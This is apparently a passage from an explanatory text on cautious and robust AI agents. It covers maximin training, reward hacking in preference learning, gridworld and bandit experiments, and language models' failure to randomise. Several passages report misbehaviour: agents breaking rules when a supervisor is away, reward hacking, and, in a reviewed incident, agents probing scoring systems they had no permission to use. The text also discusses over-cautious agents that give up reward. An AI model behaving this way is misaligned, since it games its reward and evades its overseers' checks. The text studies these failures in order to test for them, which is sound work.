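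Liu and colleagues emphasise that maximin had the better worst-case reward, which is expected because it was trained on that quantity. The actual values are more worrying. In the other four environments, which include traffic control and a simulated pandemic, the maximin policies trained with the chosen settings had worst cases between about 1.4 and 268 standard deviations below the reference policy. Copying the reference policy guarantees exactly 0, so a true maximin policy can't have a negative worst case. Training evidently didn't find the policy that the theory describes, so the theorem's guarantee of improvement doesn't apply to the policies it did find.

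Maximin still improved on the reference policy in the pandemic simulation, with a true reward of −11.01 against −12.01. ORPO scored −12.84, which is worse than the reference and therefore counts as reward hacking under the paper's definition. Gains like maximin's were measured on particular true rewards, and the guarantee does not imply them.

The assumed correlation also has to be roughly right. In a small tomato-watering task, the reference earned a true reward of 5.96. Maximin earned 8.24 when it assumed a correlation of 0.4, but only 0.13 when it assumed 0.1 and 0.37 when it assumed 0.9, so trusting the proxy too little hurt performance about as much as trusting it too much. A designer could estimate the correlation from a sample of behaviour with trustworthy labels, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the resulting confidence interval.

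### Good answers that look bad

Sparse data can also make a reward model underrate an answer, and most forms of pessimism don't correct this. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish this error from overrating. In *Type I* reward hacking, a poor answer that appears rarely in the data wins its few comparisons by luck, and training makes it common. In *Type II*, a good but rare answer loses by luck, and training suppresses it.

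Comparisons are noisy, so an answer can lose one by luck. If an answer is compared only once, with an answer whose reward is lower by 1, the higher-reward answer still loses 27% of the time.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that common methods can suffer from both errors, using bandits with three arms and rewards between 0 and 1. In the first construction, the best arm makes up more than half of the data and a poor arm appears once. With probability of at least about 10%, DPO and several variants end up more than 0.15 below the best policy available to them. As long as the poor arm stays this rare, more data doesn't bring that probability to zero. In the second construction, the initial policy is already the best available, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1 with the same probability. Several of these methods penalise divergence from the initial policy, but that doesn't prevent either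 failure. These are existence proofs about small, purpose-built problems, so they don't establish how often real training runs fail this way.

Pessimism addresses Type I errors. The POWER method maximises reward under an unfavourable but plausible reading of the comparisons, and gives more weight to answers that the data cover well. In theory, it performs comparably to the best policy that the data cover. This guarantee does not extend to good answers with little coverage, which a pessimistic rule may mark down even further. An unusual proof or an original piece of writing has little coverage when few people have judged anything like it. In the earlier example, if the nine reward models that gave 2 were right and the other was wrong, the cautious agent gives up a reward of 1 by picking the sure answer.

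A separate remedy for Type II, *dynamic labels*, gradually shifts the recorded preference in poorly covered comparisons during training, towards a value at which it no longer changes the policy. This prevents a single unlucky comparison from destroying the initial model's tendency to give a good answer, but it can't uncover good answers that neither the model nor the data favour.

Across several training set-ups, the combined method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness. It also preserved or improved the models' mathematical reasoning, which DPO sometimes damaged. Both helpfulness tests use a language model as the judge, so the scores could reflect some of the biases that the method is supposed to resist.

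## Testing the agent and measuring what caution costs

An agent can be safe on one uncertainty set and fail on another, so a claim of robustness means little unless the set is specified. A fair test runs the agent against the worst mechanism in that set, typical ones, and a few outside it. Testers should report the guarantee alongside the reward the agent gave up to get it.

The interval bandit shows why one test isn't enough. One of its arms gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The table compares the maximin agent's average reward per round with the minimum that Exp3's regret bound allows, if the probabilities stay fixed for 10,000 rounds.

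| Test | Chances of arms 1 and 2 | Always arm 2 | Exp3, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the set | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Middle of the set | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Best case for arm 1 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Outside the set | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

In the last row, arm 2 has dropped below its supposed minimum, and the maximin agent keeps pulling it while Exp3 moves to arm 1.

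The worst mechanism is often hard to find, and it differs from agent to agent. It may be one corner of the ranges for a fixed policy, but a mechanism that reacts to past pulls for a learner. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained separate adversaries against people and against Q-learning. Drawing mechanisms at random is a poor substitute for searching, because if one in 1,000 defeats the agent, 1,000 draws will miss every such mechanism 37% of the time. Even a good search gives only an upper limit on the guarantee, and a lower limit requires a proof.

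Rare catastrophes are hard to rule out by testing. If 200 independent runs produce no catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

### The friend-or-foe room

An early test of whether agents adapt to friendly and hostile rewards comes from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small environments in which an agent moves around a grid one cell at a time. In this one, the agent starts in a room with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward, and it has to pick a box. There are three kinds of room:

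- In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's choice and puts the reward in that box.
- In the red room, a foe makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the other box.
- In the white room, chance decides.

The friend and the foe both predict the agent's next choice from an average of its past choices, weighted toward recent ones. As with Ortega and Legg's bandits, the agent should stick to one box with the friend and choose at random against the foe. In the white room, it should learn which box contains the reward more often. Leike and colleagues trained agents on each room separately but wanted a single algorithm that does well in all three.

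The tests used two algorithms that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one it rates highest, while A2C directly learns the probability of taking each action. Both did well in the green room, and Rainbow also did well in the white room in most runs. A2C learned to randomise against the foe and came close to the best score in all three rooms.

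In the red room, Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until one of its random exploratory moves took it left or right, which substituted for randomising its own choice. This worked while exploration was frequent, but the training schedule reduced random moves to 1% of steps. If half of those go sideways, the agent waits 200 steps on average, which is longer than the 100-step limit on an episode.

A2C's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Leike and colleagues ran 20 copies of each agent and dropped the worst 25%, partly because A2C sometimes collapsed into nearly deterministic behaviour. That collapse is the failure the red room test should detect. The foe is also easy to beat. It uses an average of the agent's past choices to predict which box the agent will avoid, and always puts the reward there. An agent that remembered its own choices could compute the same average and find the reward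 every time. Randomising is best only for agents without memory, like the two tested, so Leike and colleagues compared them with the best memoryless policy.

Another environment in the set tests agents outside their training conditions. An agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge and is then tested on a map where the bridge has moved by one cell. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. On the new map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

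Later tests of robustness to hostile rewards go further. For example, *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* also tested its trained learner on attackers unlike those in its training, and the learner could still recover.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues compare too much caution with too little in a bandit with two arms. One arm pays 1 with a chance of 0.7 and the other with a chance of 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all there is to it. In a risky world, the *better* arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 on each pull. (The agent can still switch arms afterwards, so this "trap" is a large loss but not an irreversible one.)

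All the agents begin with even odds on which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and values each arm as if the world were the worse of the two kinds. The benchmark for regret is the best policy for someone who knows which world the agent is in. Each pull adds its expected loss to the regret, whether or not a catastrophe occurs.

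| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always take the action that looks best. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, which explores more. With the wrong prior in mostly risky worlds, the extra exploration barely helped, and median regret was still 595.2. With the right prior, it raised median regret from 9.6 to 28.8.

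The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, from a 1% chance of losing 1,000 minus the arm's extra reward of 0.4. In the median run in mostly risky worlds, then, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once and the misled Bayesian agent pulled it 63 or 64 times. The misled agent apparently learned of the danger only from its first catastrophe. An agent that kept pulling the trapped arm until then would have a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 100 rounds, close to the reported 65%.

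In mostly safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm about 99 times in 100. It learned which arm was better and then avoided it, so it earned about 30 when 70 was available.

### When expected value also avoids the trap

Suppose an agent knows which arm is better and believes the world is risky with probability *p*. Compared with the worse arm, the better one gains 0.4 a round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. Its expected advantage is

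0.4(1 − *p*) − 9.6*p* = 0.4 − 10*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 0.04. An agent that maximises expected reward from round to round therefore also avoids the better arm once it puts the risk above 4%. Maximin changes the choice only when the agent's estimate is below that, and it improves the average outcome only if the true risk is higher.

An agent that plans ahead can accept a little more risk, because it can leave the arm after the first catastrophe. Over 100 rounds in a risky world, it would pull the trapped arm about 63 times on average and lose about 609, whereas in a safe world it would gain 40. It therefore breaks even when the probability of a risky world is about 6%.

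The choice of Bayesian agents therefore matters. One had the right prior, and the other put the risk at 1% when it was 99%. A Bayesian agent that started at 50%, because it had no idea either way, would have behaved almost exactly like the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment shows that a confident mistake about an opponent or a hazard can greatly reduce an agent's reward, which is a fair reply to Harsanyi's trust in expected utility. It doesn't show that a Bayesian agent needs an accurate prior, since here any estimate of the risk above 4% would have been enough.

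Minimax regret would hardly have helped in the safe worlds. An agent that uses it and knows the arms pulls the better arm 4% of the time, which lowers the largest expected regret from 0.4 to 0.384 per round.

When only 1% of worlds are risky, the median and the 95th percentile may not reflect what happens in those worlds. By the same calculation, the risky worlds add about 6 to the average regret of an agent that stays on the better arm until a catastrophe. That is still far below 39.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent's caution adds more regret than it prevents at this level of risk, even when catastrophes are counted.

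Aryal and colleagues report no test outside the two kinds of world, such as a world where the *worse* arm carries the 1% chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent would settle on that arm, believing it safe, and stay until the first catastrophe. Its expected regret would be about 660 over 100 rounds, while a Bayesian agent that thought the world safe would mostly pull the other arm and lose little. Caution about one danger can thus lead an agent into another that its hypotheses leave out.

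The experiment is also small, with two arms and two kinds of world, and the catastrophe rates suggest about 200 runs per setting.

### Language models that need to be unpredictable

The red room has a close counterpart in recent work on language models. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play *asymmetric matching pennies*, a game for two players, Row and Column. Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice first. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match.

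In the simplest version, the winner earns two base prizes and the other player earns one. Row can guarantee an average of 1.5 base prizes by choosing each action half the time. If Column can predict Row's choice, Row earns only 1.

Each model made every decision in a fresh conversation. In this version, with reasoning on but no source of random numbers, all six models chose whichever action came first in the prompt at least 96% of the time. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Anyone who knew the order of the options could therefore have held these models close to 1 base prize.

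Foster found this problem by looking at each version of the prompt separately. The pooled results hide it because he listed each action first in half of the prompts, so overall the models chose Top about half the time, as they would have if they were choosing at random.

Foster also raised Row's prize for matching on Top. With a prize of eight, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people did the same. If Column responds by playing Right, Row again earns about 1.

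Foster's benchmark for this version is *equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Equilibrium differs from maximin here because Column is no longer trying to minimise Row's prize. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, which guarantees only 1.5, whereas playing Top one eighth of the time guarantees 1.875. A designer who wants a guaranteed reward should therefore test the guarantee directly instead of relying on distance from equilibrium.

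In a sample of replies that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always computed the equilibrium probabilities, then argued for a single action and chose it. Yang and Zhang (2025) had reported the same gap between calculating and acting in *Failure to Mix*, a short preprint. When asked to answer "1" with a probability of 49%, models answered "0" nearly every time.

A second task in Foster's study gave the models the probabilities to use, so it tested only whether they could follow them. Without a random number tool, their choice frequencies were off by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. With one, the error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Showing the models their own past choices was not an adequate substitute, because the overall frequencies looked right but the sequence of choices was predictable. When told to choose evenly, five of the six models switched actions in 80% to 99% of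 consecutive decisions, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would usually win. Gemma 4 chose each action exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-decision sequences, while fair coin flips would do so in about 12.

In the game itself, models that had the tool did not always use it. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of decisions in the simplest version but in only 7% once the prize for Top was higher. To measure how much an opponent could gain, Foster used half of a model's choices to pick the opponent's best reply and scored that reply on the other half, which avoids mistaking noise for a pattern. Even when the models had the tool, an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of them. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

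These games involved no real money, and no opponent was learning from the models' choices, so a live adversary might do better or worse. A designer who knows the right odds can fix the problem by specifying them and having an ordinary program make the draw.

### Unknown odds and changing rewards

Tests with unknown odds suggest that language models can be too cautious. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave language models a choice that Ellsberg had given people, between a gamble with known, even odds and an urn with unknown odds. Most of the models picked the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do.

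That result shows a preference for known odds but not what the preference costs. If both bets pay the same prize and neither colour is more likely, picking the known one loses nothing on average. A better test would raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switches. Someone who treats the unknown odds as even should prefer a $120 prize on that urn, worth $60 on average, to a $100 prize on the known gamble, worth $50. A model that refuses gives up an average of $10 a round to know the odds.

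In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on repeated choices in which the losses could change arbitrarily or adversarially. After each round, the models saw the loss of every action, which makes learning easier than in a bandit problem. In many cases their hindsight regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but in some simple cases GPT-4's did not. These models are old, so the method matters more now than the scores. Park and colleagues also proposed training a model directly to reduce its regret, which improved results where the models had failed.

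A rival's weakness can also lead a model to abandon a safe strategy. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models could randomise when told that this was the equilibrium, but stopped doing so to exploit weaker, predictable opponents. This is sensible if the opponent really is weak, but a clever opponent could pretend to be predictable and then switch, so a test should include an opponent that does this.

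### Finding out how the scoring works

An agent that doesn't know how its work will be scored can try to find out, as well as acting cautiously. Learning the scoring rule can raise a maximin agent's guarantee, just as asking people what they wanted did in the infra-Bayesian example. An agent that maximises expected reward has a similar incentive to learn the rule.

The agent might get this information by asking its designers, which is usually what they would want. But it might also inspect the scoring program or probe systems it has no permission to use. All these sources are equally useful to the agent unless the designers forbid or penalise the use of some of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a security incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents seemed to act mainly because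 they wanted to understand how their scorer worked.

Telling the agent the scoring rule removes this incentive but makes any flaw in the rule easier to exploit. Designers can avoid part of the problem by stating plainly what they want, giving the agent a permitted way to ask questions, and judging the result by a separate measure that the agent can't see. Leike and colleagues built such a hidden measure into each of their environments.

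A good test also checks whether the agent follows the rules when it can tell it is unsupervised. In one of Leike and colleagues' environments, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Testing them only with the supervisor present would not have revealed this.

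### Signs of too much and too little caution

An agent is probably too cautious if:

- its guarantee is no better than that of doing nothing;
- its regret under ordinary conditions keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, as in the safe worlds of the trap bandit;
- no increase in the reward for an uncertain option ever changes its choice;
- it keeps asking its mentor about situations almost identical to ones the mentor has already dealt with.

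It is probably not cautious enough if:

- an opponent who has seen its past choices can predict the next one and profit from it;
- it discovers a serious danger only by suffering the harm;
- its observed reward rises while an independent measure of its work gets worse;
- a small change outside the uncertainty set turns a good result into a disastrous one;
- it breaks rules when unsupervised, or looks for the scoring rule where it has no permission to look.
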